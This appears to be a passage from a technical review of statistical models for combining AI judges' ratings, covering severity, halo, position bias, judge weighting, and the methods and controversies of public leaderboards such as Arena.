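On the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave marks averaging 30 points above the human reference, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Their marks correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.50 and 0.53. Correlation ignores constant differences, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not notice the 219-point gap between them. The human marks came from essay-correction websites and may be too harsh or too lenient overall, but that would not change the gap between the two judges.

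Two trained people marked each of the English essays, and their average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale. Those of the most and least severe AI judges differed by 15–33% of the scale. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on a like-for-like measure the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

However, AI raters are not always harsh. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English assessment. The wording of the instructions may also affect severity. When Sunkavalli paraphrased them, the judges' severity ranking hardly changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

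Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a consistent difference in the other direction for hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. A higher mark means a more hateful comment, so a rater with low severity is quick to flag hatred. On 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, all nine language models were less severe than the median person. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index.

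A constant offset is easy to remove if people have marked some of the same work. Using 100 human-marked essays as anchors, Sunkavalli reduced the judges' typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which can't be corrected by adjusting every score by the same amount. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

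### Halo and changes of version

Halo is a rater's tendency to let a general impression influence the marks for separate criteria. If a well-written essay gets high marks for its argument just because it reads well, its five marks contain less information than five independent ones. To measure halo, Sunkavalli removed the effects that the many-facet model predicts and checked whether the residuals for different criteria still correlated.

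In the planned comparison, AI judges appeared to show more halo than trained people, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. But it compared AI marks on Portuguese essays with human marks on English ones. When Sunkavalli had the AI judges mark the English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median AI judge had a halo of 0.19, and the two people had 0.36 and 0.47. The human figures had risen because Sunkavalli now fitted people and AI judges together, so halo figures from different studies are hardly comparable. There is better evidence for the practical remedy of asking for each criterion in a separate call, which roughly halved the halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

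Human examiners can drift as they tire or change their standards, but a hosted AI judge can change all at once when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions and found a clear shift in severity each time. Marks fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and fell by only 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. All the judges ran on one platform, so changes in its software may have contributed. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would give much lower marks even if the pupils wrote equally well.

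Re-marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but revealing the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Agreement with people changed in four of the five cases, though the measure used, a weighted kappa, partly reflects severity too. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay the same while severity changed.

### What cancels in a comparison

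If one rater compares two outputs, that rater's severity lowers both impressions equally:

(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

This is why harsh and lenient examiners could share a scale in comparative judgement, and why a Bradley–Terry fit needs no terms for rater severity. It also means that two teams of raters can contribute to one scale without judging any of the same outputs, as long as their comparisons link all the outputs.

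Sunkavalli's analysis of the Portuguese marks gives an idea of how much a comparison could gain.

| Source of variation in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences in severity between judges | 16.7% |
| Disagreement between judges about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated marks by one judge | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
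| Differences in severity that depend on the topic | 1.0% |

When different judges mark two essays on the same topic, the error in each mark comes from both kinds of severity, from disagreement about particular essays, and from variation between repeats. Having the same judge mark both essays cancels the severity, which removes about 45% of the error variance. The disagreement about particular essays remains and accounts for 14.3% of the total, almost as much as the main severity effect.

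Severity also matters when a vote includes an absolute judgement. A harsh voter on Arena will choose "both are bad" more often than a lenient one, even if both rank every pair of answers the same way. If a developer gets comparisons by subtracting one mark from another, a lenient rater who gives every answer the top mark will produce only ties.

A model of one judge's comparisons can include the parts that do not cancel:

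log-odds that A wins = γ × (s(A) − s(B)) + t(A) − t(B) ± h

Here γ is the judge's discrimination, t is the judge's personal taste for each output, and h is the advantage of the first position, added if A comes first and subtracted if B does. A judge with a γ of zero ignores quality. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets γ to one and both t and h to zero for every judge.

### Taste and disagreement about particular outputs

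Raters can have the same average severity and still disagree about particular outputs. Sachdeva and Boudol let each AI rater's severity vary by question and found that 30 of the 90 combinations of rater and question departed significantly from the general pattern. The language models readily called a comment hate speech overall but were less likely than people to say that it dehumanized a group or called for violence. Severity also varied with the target of a comment. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the general pattern predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. If one of these models compared a comment about Muslims with a similar comment about gay people, the difference in severity would not cancel out.

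People and language models also seem to find different cases hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 open-weight language models mark 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already marked. They fitted the many-facet model separately to the people's marks and the language models' marks, and called a case hard if its marks were far from the fitted model's predictions.

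The human and AI judges' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert humans and the seven larger AI judges. The correlation for difficulty was about 0.09 in both analyses. Some of this weak agreement must be due to noise, since each case had only a few human marks, but noise can't so easily explain the differences between criteria. By Cong and colleagues' measure, 75% of cases were hard for the AI judges when the criterion was consistency, against 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people. A single measure of reliability for each judge would not show these differences.

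### Position bias as home advantage

The h in the general formula adds the same amount to the first answer's log-odds of winning in every comparison. Sports statisticians use this term for home advantage, and Elo++ has a similar one for White's advantage in chess.

To estimate h, an analyst can show the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is A's lead in quality, and half their difference, 0.49, is h. Without the advantage from position, A would win 71% of the time. If two answers were equally good, the first would win 62% of the time.

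A simpler correction is to average the two win rates, which gives 70% here. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this before fitting any scores. The two methods diverge when the bias is strong. If A wins 99% of the time in first place and 50% in second, averaging gives 74.5%, while the home-advantage formula gives 91%. Which is more accurate depends on how the bias arises. The formula works well for a judge that gives the first answer a small bonus every time, but less well for one that sometimes picks the first answer without comparing the two. If the judge in the first example did that in 20% of cases and judged the rest fairly, A's fair win rate would be 75%.

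Random ordering stops position bias from favouring any one model on average, although the bias still pulls win rates toward one half. But if a model appears first in 60% of its comparisons, an h of 0.49 gives it a false lead of about 17 Elo points over an equal opponent. Each judge also needs its own value of h, because some are far more sensitive to order than others.

The order of questions can also affect marks. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions about hate speech, so that the question about genocide came first. Four of the nine language models, the least capable ones, then became significantly less likely to give high marks. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a step on the scale fell by almost half.

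### Careless raters

A comparison can also go wrong because the rater isn't paying attention. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013 for paid online workers, gives each rater a number η between 0 and 1. If the Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability p of winning, the rater picks A with probability

η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

A rater with an η of 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with an η of ½ chooses at random, and one with an η of 0 reverses the usual preferences.

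Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, first posted in October 2025, propose a Bayesian model called BBQ. In their version, a rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise guesses:

q × p + (1 − q) × ½

The two formulas are identical when η = (1 + q)/2, so BBQ is Crowd-BT without the raters who reverse their preferences. BBQ adds a new choice of priors and a fitting procedure in which no step makes the fit worse. The fitting procedure matters in practice because Crowd-BT failed to converge with only one or two raters.

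The largest gains were in a study in which people compared images from 28 compression systems. Aczel and colleagues drew thousands of random samples of the raters and checked how often each method ranked the same system first as the official results of an outside competition did.

| Raters | Ordinary model with a prior | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened for eyesight and display quality | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
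| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Full dataset | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Screening the raters improved the results more than any formula did. The three methods matched the competition's full ranking almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.92 on the full dataset, so BBQ mainly helped to identify the winner. On three of the other five datasets, the ordinary model already found the winner every time. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

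### Judges that differ in discrimination

Language models don't lose concentration as people do, but some are better than others at telling similar answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, therefore give each judge a discrimination, γ, as in the general formula above:

P(judge picks A) = σ(γ × (s(A) − s(B)))

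A low γ and a low q have similar effects on close pairs but different effects on lopsided ones. Suppose a judge with a γ of 1 picks A 75% of the time. A judge with a γ of ½ and one who guesses half the time would both pick A about 63% of the time. On a pair where the first judge picks A 99% of the time, the judge with the low γ picks A 91% of the time, but the one who guesses does so only about 75% of the time. Easy pairs therefore help to distinguish a weak judge (low γ) from a careless one (low q).

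The model estimates the scores and the judges' discriminations (γ) together. Each result moves the scores in proportion to γ times the gap between the result and the model's prediction. The information in a vote on a close pair grows with the square of γ, so one vote from a judge with a γ of 2 is as informative as four votes from judges with a γ of 1. A developer could include γ in a reward model's loss to give erratic labellers less influence.

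Xu, Tan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10 to 100 models and 5 to 20 judges, repeating each setting 500 times. The method's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained them less often, and the gap grew with more comparisons.

For example, suppose A, B and C are one unit apart, and two judges with discriminations of 5 and 0.2 do equal numbers of comparisons. In the pooled votes, A beats B 77% of the time, B beats C 77% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that A should beat C 92% of the time. With equal numbers of votes per pair, the best-fitting scores put neighbours 0.90 apart instead of 1.00. More votes narrow the interval around 0.90 until it no longer contains the correct value.

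The example also shows a limit of the simulation. The order of A, B and C is still right, because every judge tends to prefer the better item. Xu, Tan and colleagues drew pairs and judges almost uniformly at random, so the ordinary model would also find the right order in their simulation with enough data. Its intervals fail because it gets the gaps between items wrong. With plenty of data, the order could be wrong only if the schedule were uneven, for instance if the weak judges saw mostly certain pairs.

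The test on real data used early Chatbot Arena conversations, with ten AI judges in place of the original voters. The ranking of 20 models correlated with the ranking from human votes at 0.996 with weights and 0.970 without. The weighted version put GPT-4 first, as people did, while the unweighted version put it third. But GPT-4's weighted lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each score had an interval of about ±0.21, so this correction could easily be luck. The weighted intervals were slightly narrower on average (0.264 against 0.278), but they were wider relative to the gaps between models, because the weighted scores covered a range of 1.31 instead of 1.93.

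In another test, Xu, Tan and colleagues mixed two judges they considered good with six they considered poor. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference was the weighted model's own ranking from the full dataset, which favours the weighted method. The two good judges received the highest discriminations, 3.5 and 2.9, but one of the supposedly poor judges received 2.8, and another only 0.05.

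### Juries of language models

Qian and colleagues used a similar model, BT-σ, to combine the judgments of eight small open-weight judges. BT-σ uses each judge's stated probability instead of a plain choice. The judges compared summaries of 100 news articles, and the researchers measured the rank correlation between the resulting scores and human marks.

| Method | Rank correlation with human marks |
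|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley–Terry with equal weights | 0.494 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 |
| Best single judge, with Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

Fitting scores helped more than weighting the judges did, and the weighted jury of eight was no better than its best member, Google's Gemma-2-9B. A jury can still protect against choosing a bad judge, because a developer without human marks would not know in advance which one was best. On a second dataset of chatbot replies, weighting helped on some criteria and hurt slightly on others.

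The learned weights correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people and at 0.90 with how rarely its choices formed cycles, so they measure consistency better than accuracy.

### When judges share a mistake

All these methods estimate how reliable each judge is from the votes alone, which is their main weakness. Suppose there are many pairs of answers in which the longer one is worse. Three judges pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and two careful judges pick the better one 80% of the time. With equal weights, the better answers win 44% of the votes. Scores based on length fit three judges well, while scores based on quality fit only two, so a model that learns discriminations ends up with scores based on length and gives the careful judges a weight close to zero. The result then depends almost entirely on the other three judges, and the better answers' share of the weighted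 vote falls to about 20%.

Crowd-BT could do even worse, because it allows for raters who reverse the usual preferences. It would give the careful judges an η of 0.2 and count their votes for the better answers as evidence against those answers.

Xu, Tan and colleagues' proof shows that reversing the sign of every score and every discrimination leaves all the predictions the same. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether the judges reward quality or its opposite, so the model requires the assumption that discriminations are positive.

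Aczel and colleagues found that raters' estimated quality correlated with their agreement with the final ranking, at 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones. That seems reasonable for image compression, since someone with a poor display sees less detail. But a rater of chatbot answers may disagree because of expertise or different needs, and a low weight would then discount a legitimate minority view.

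Qian and colleagues reply that BT-σ rewards internal consistency, so a consistent minority can still have a large influence. This is true if the majority is erratic. If the majority is also consistent, a consistent judge who ranks the outputs differently gets little weight, because all judges share one set of scores. Qian and colleagues accept this, and note that without known answers nobody can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

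Shared errors also make intervals too narrow, because the judge-aware model assumes that judges err independently. If the errors of eight judges have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the eight provide only about as much information as 1.8 independent judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues recommend judges from different model families, which should help to the extent that those families make different mistakes.

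### Checking judges against known answers

Questions with known answers show how much harm shared biases do in practice. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, converted five benchmarks into open-ended questions and had a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, compare answers without seeing the solutions. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 10 to 27 language models per benchmark. On four benchmarks, this ranking ordered only 6–9% of the pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy. On the fifth, SimpleQA, it ordered 20% differently, compared with 38% when the same judge instead marked each answer as right or wrong.

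These rankings were good even though almost 60% of the comparisons were between two correct or two incorrect answers. In those comparisons, the judge tended to favour answers that kept repeating themselves after the conclusion. Remeli and Hardt also added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for length, formatting and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family, much as a sports rating adds a term for home advantage, but the rankings changed little.

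This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, and a small bias matters most when two models are nearly equal. Their questions also had right answers. When people ask for a poem or advice, a judge's preference for a certain style may account for most of the difference between two models' ratings. Finally, an extra term can remove only a bias that someone has thought to measure.

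Test companies check their raters more directly by mixing in responses that experts have already marked, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. Raters who disagree with the experts too often may have to retrain, have their work marked again, or lose the job. AI developers can do the same with pairs that trusted people have judged, and weight each judge by its accuracy on those pairs instead of its agreement with other judges. In the example with the longer answers, this would favour the two careful judges. A hundred trusted pairs can measure an accuracy of 80% to within about eight points, which easily separates it from 20%.

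Trusted labels can also correct the final result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One estimates how often the judge makes each kind of error and adjusts for it. The other, prediction-powered inference, takes the average difference between human and AI verdicts on a small sample and adds it to the AI judge's overall result. For example, suppose an AI judge prefers model A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People check 400 of these and prefer A in 54%, while the judge preferred A in 61% of the same 400. The corrected estimate is 60 − 7, or 53%.

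The correction removes the bias however many judges share it, but the small human sample limits its precision, so a cheap judge is useful only if it is already fairly accurate. If people and the judge disagree on 10% of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from the 400 human verdicts alone. If they disagree on 25%, the standard error is again about 2.5, so the 10,000 AI verdicts add no precision.

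On matters of taste, evaluators also have to decide whose labels to trust. If the labels come from experts who want detailed answers, a judge that suits beginners will look inaccurate, so each group needs its own trusted labels.

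## Observations of public AI leaderboards

Weighting judges and checking them against trusted labels makes better use of existing votes. Companies ranked on a public leaderboard also influence which votes are collected, because they decide which models to enter and when. Arena is the best case to study because it has revised its scoring several times in public and outsiders have examined its records closely.

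### What Arena borrowed

Each of Arena's main revisions resembles something that sports or survey statisticians already did, and each left something out.

| Date | Revision | Precedent | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, at launch | Elo ratings | Chess | A released model's skill stays fixed |
| Later in 2023 | Bradley–Terry scores | Sports statistics | A separate probability for ties |
| August 2024 | Terms for length and formatting | Home advantage | Style is part of the answer |
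| July 2025 | Extra weight for models with few votes | Survey weights | A prior for newcomers |
| May 2026 | Terms for position and for the company behind the earlier conversation | Home advantage | Different tie rates in different kinds of battle |

### Length and formatting

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for length and for markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. The ranking changed. With such terms, the formula is

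log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each b measures how strongly that feature influences votes. The software fits the b's together with the models' scores. It can separate a feature's effect from a model's score because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some battles and shorter ones in others.

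Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time when A's answer is longer and 44% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds of A winning are 0.58 and −0.24. Half their sum, 0.17 (29 Elo points), is A's lead after adjusting for length. Half their difference, 0.41, is the effect of being longer. If A writes the longer answer in 90% of battles, it wins 62% overall, so a fit that ignores length would put it 85 Elo points ahead.

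It is fair to remove home advantage from a sports rating because the schedule decides who plays at home, whereas an answer's length comes from the model being rated. If A's answers are longer because they include a worked example, and voters like the example, the regression attributes those votes to length and lowers A's score, even though A gave people what they wanted. Correcting a tennis rating for fast serves would be the same mistake. If the extra length is padding that voters mistake for thoroughness, the correction is right. The votes could be identical in both cases, so the regression can't distinguish them.

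LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to the number of emoji and to sentiment, measured on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena acknowledged that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley–Terry scores, without style control, by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in searches than in ordinary chat.

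### Measuring errors directly

By July 2026 Arena was arguing that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, and was more worried that a stylish answer can hide mistakes. Its new option looks for mistakes by extracting checkable claims from both answers in a battle and using search agents to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false.

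The scores then minimize

(1 − w) × (loss on votes) + w × (loss on factual comparisons) + a small ridge penalty

with w set to 25% unless the reader changes it. Arena checked about 130,000 text battles this way and judged 87% of the claims true. Factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with voters' preferences.

Arena says that inaccurate models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" at this weight, but a model with a large enough lead in votes still can. With only two models, the combined win rate is 0.75 times the share of votes plus 0.25 times the share of factual wins. A model with 60% of the votes stays ahead unless its factual share falls below 20%. With 52% of the votes, it falls behind if its factual share is below 44%, so the factual term can decide close contests.

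### Extra weight for models with few votes

New models start with few votes, and retired models can't collect more. In July 2025 Arena revised its vote weights so that each battle counts in inverse proportion to how often similar battles appear.

Weighting the votes makes the ratings less precise. If one kind of pairing has 1,000 votes and another has 100, and the weights give both kinds the same total influence, the 1,100 votes are only about as informative as 364 equally weighted ones. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties in the ranking after the change.

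The weights also do little to correct for a new model's luck. Counting every vote on the model ten times as much leaves a lucky 70% win rate at 70%. Correcting for luck requires a prior, such as a phantom player. Arena could add one by using the optional penalty on large scores in its published extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

### Battles inside ordinary chats

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started to count those votes. Two biases appeared. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each, which we can write as

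… + h × D + c × (m(A) − m(B))

Here D is 1 for a battle that interrupts a chat and 0 otherwise, so h is the left-hand answer's advantage in such battles. The value m is 1 if a model comes from the same company as the earlier answers and 0 otherwise.

Random placement averages out the left-hand advantage but not the company effect, because popular companies benefit from it more often. Suppose c is 0.2 and 40% of these users had been talking to a model from company X. X's models then gain an average of 0.08 in log-odds, or 14 Elo points, over models from a company that nobody had been using.

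The company term, c, is harder to interpret because it may combine two effects. A model may continue a conversation more smoothly when another of the company's models wrote the earlier turns, which has nothing to do with its general quality. But people may also have chosen that company's model because they like how its models write, which is a real preference. Because the models were chosen at random, c is a sound estimate of the total advantage, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

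Arena drops the vote if a user skips one of these battles, so they contain no ties. Counting ties as half-wins brings scores closer together, so when a fit pools different kinds of battle, the gaps between scores depend partly on how many votes come from each kind.

### Private variants and withdrawn scores

The harshest criticism of Arena concerns private testing before scores are published. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million battles among 243 models from 42 developers. They found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, collect votes on all of them, and publish only the score of the version they chose. They counted ten private variants from Google in early 2025 and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. They found none from academic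 laboratories.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It added that it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine, more than OpenAI or xAI tested. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, and some of those nine were part of their study. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. Its reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unequal advantage. Arena agrees that large laboratories submit more models because they develop more, so a rule open to everyone still gives some companies many more chances.

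Llama 4 also showed that the model on a leaderboard may not be the one people can download. Meta had entered a version customized for human preference, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the released version, published more than 2,000 battles for inspection and changed its policy.

### The luck of the best variant

Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant against equal opponents. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring variant's score is about 15 points too high on average.

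| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Arena's top two text models were seven points apart in November 2026, so an excess of 15 points could change their order. The usual confidence interval does not account for this excess, because it is calculated as if nobody had picked the model for its score. For the best of ten equal variants, the 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a variant that was not picked for its score.

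Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among ten variants scores about 22 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead is real. Arena emphasizes this real gain, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. These figures can't both be true of the same simulation, because the best score rises with the number of variants. Arena correctly objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 3,000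 votes against equal opponents gives a standard error of 6.3 points and an excess of 14 points for the best of 50. A distortion of 10 to 20 points therefore seems much more plausible than one of 100.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small trial on the live site, entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the intervals overlap, and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't refute the criticism, because selecting the best of several scores exploits this kind of noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably a real difference in what voters liked.

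Arena also says the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. If the votes from before the selection stay in the fit, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. An excess of 15 points falls to about 8 once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to 1.5 once it has nine times as many. Dropping the old votes would remove the bias at once. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes since July 1. For models it tested anonymously before release, it has instead used a "preliminary" label since September 2025, which stays until enough new votes have come in.

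If all ten scores were public, an analyst could also use a prior to pull each one toward their average, which would remove most of the luck in the top score. The analyst can't do this if the company hides nine of them, and according to Arena's FAQ, only models that meet the conditions for public release are ranked.

In sport, results usually can't be withdrawn. A chess player can't enter ten rated tournaments under false names and report only the best result. Sports that count only the best attempt, such as the long jump, limit how many attempts each athlete gets. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena adopt both safeguards by keeping every score public and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

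### Unequal shares of votes and prompts

Arena also shows some models far more often than others. In early 2025 the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI each took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the site for users. The pairing rule in its original paper was different and favoured pairs with uncertain results.

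Extra votes narrow the interval around a model's score but don't raise the score if the Bradley–Terry model is right. The larger advantage may come from the prompts, because a company that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19% of all the data and OpenAI 20%. Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

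To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training data. They measured each version's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
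| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. Arena objected that this didn't show a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes. The objection was fair in 2025, but in October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained image generators on five million of its own votes, together with explicit quality criteria, and that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, had reached second place on the live leaderboard. Training on Arena's votes can evidently raise a model's rank with human voters, at least for images. This doesn't establish whether people outside Arena would also prefer the new images.

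Another disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that open-weight models, whose parameters are public but whose training data or code may not be, received another 29.7%. The two shares total 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

### Retired models

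Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88–89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena's policy allowed a model to be retired after 3,000 votes if newer or better-value models had overtaken it, so quality or price could partly explain the difference. Arena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

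Retiring a model does little harm if prompts stay the same, because old results remain valid. But prompts change over time, and the share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually replacing the first. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted but B never faced D on the new task, and the final ranking of the four models changed.

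Keeping a few old models in play would reduce this problem. Singh and colleagues also warn that retiring models could split the record into groups with no link between them, so that Ford's condition fails. They show in simulations that this can happen, but not that it has happened to Arena's record. Arena still uses battles against retired models when it fits the scores, which helps keep the record connected.

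### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Because trying every subset would take too long, they estimated how much each individual vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that most favoured the leader, and refitted the scores. The method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, but the refit confirms every change it reports.

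| Record | Results | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

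In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Upsets have the most influence because a result moves a score in proportion to how surprising it is. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes that carry 0.2 units of information each, and it loses a battle that it had a 95% chance of winning. Removing that loss raises its score by 0.95/1,000 in log-odds, or about a sixth of an Elo point. Removing two such votes can only reorder models that are at most about a third of a point apart, which is much less than the standard error of 5.5 points.

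The 0.003% figure mostly reflects a tie between the top two models, which an interval for their difference would also have shown. Basketball rankings are almost as sensitive, so the problem isn't specific to AI or to careless voters. More worryingly, Arena's interval-based ranking had the same weakness. Some leaderboards had a single model in first place, but removing a small share of votes produced a tie for first.

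Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more stable when scores are further apart. A larger lead at the top could make the ranking more stable whoever the voters were. Votes cast in bad faith can also change the order when leads are small, and Arena removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

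### A leaderboard on which the models vote

*Decentralized Arena* (2026) replaces human voters with the ranked language models themselves, which judge one another's answers in pairs so that no single judge's bias decides the ranking. With 66 models there are 2,145 pairs, and comparing them all again for each new model would take a lot of computation. The method instead finds the new model's approximate rank first and then refines it. Its scores had a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements.

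That figure is the best case, and high correlations are easier to reach when a list includes both very strong and very weak models. Refining a new model's place also resembles the adaptive pairing that stretched scores in school examinations, so it would be worth checking the results with random pairs. Pooling many judges dilutes each model's bias towards its own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. But pooling does not remove a bias that most of the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

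### Agent Arena: random assignment in place of votes

AI agents now spend many steps on a task, using tools and writing files, and few users would want to supervise two of them doing the same job. For the agent leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026, each user therefore works with one agent, and the site picks the underlying model at random. Arena calculates

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

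and gives each model equal weight in the second average. Because the chance of drawing a given model changes over time, the calculation weights each session by the inverse of that chance. It also gives recent sessions more weight, as Elo++ does with recent chess games.

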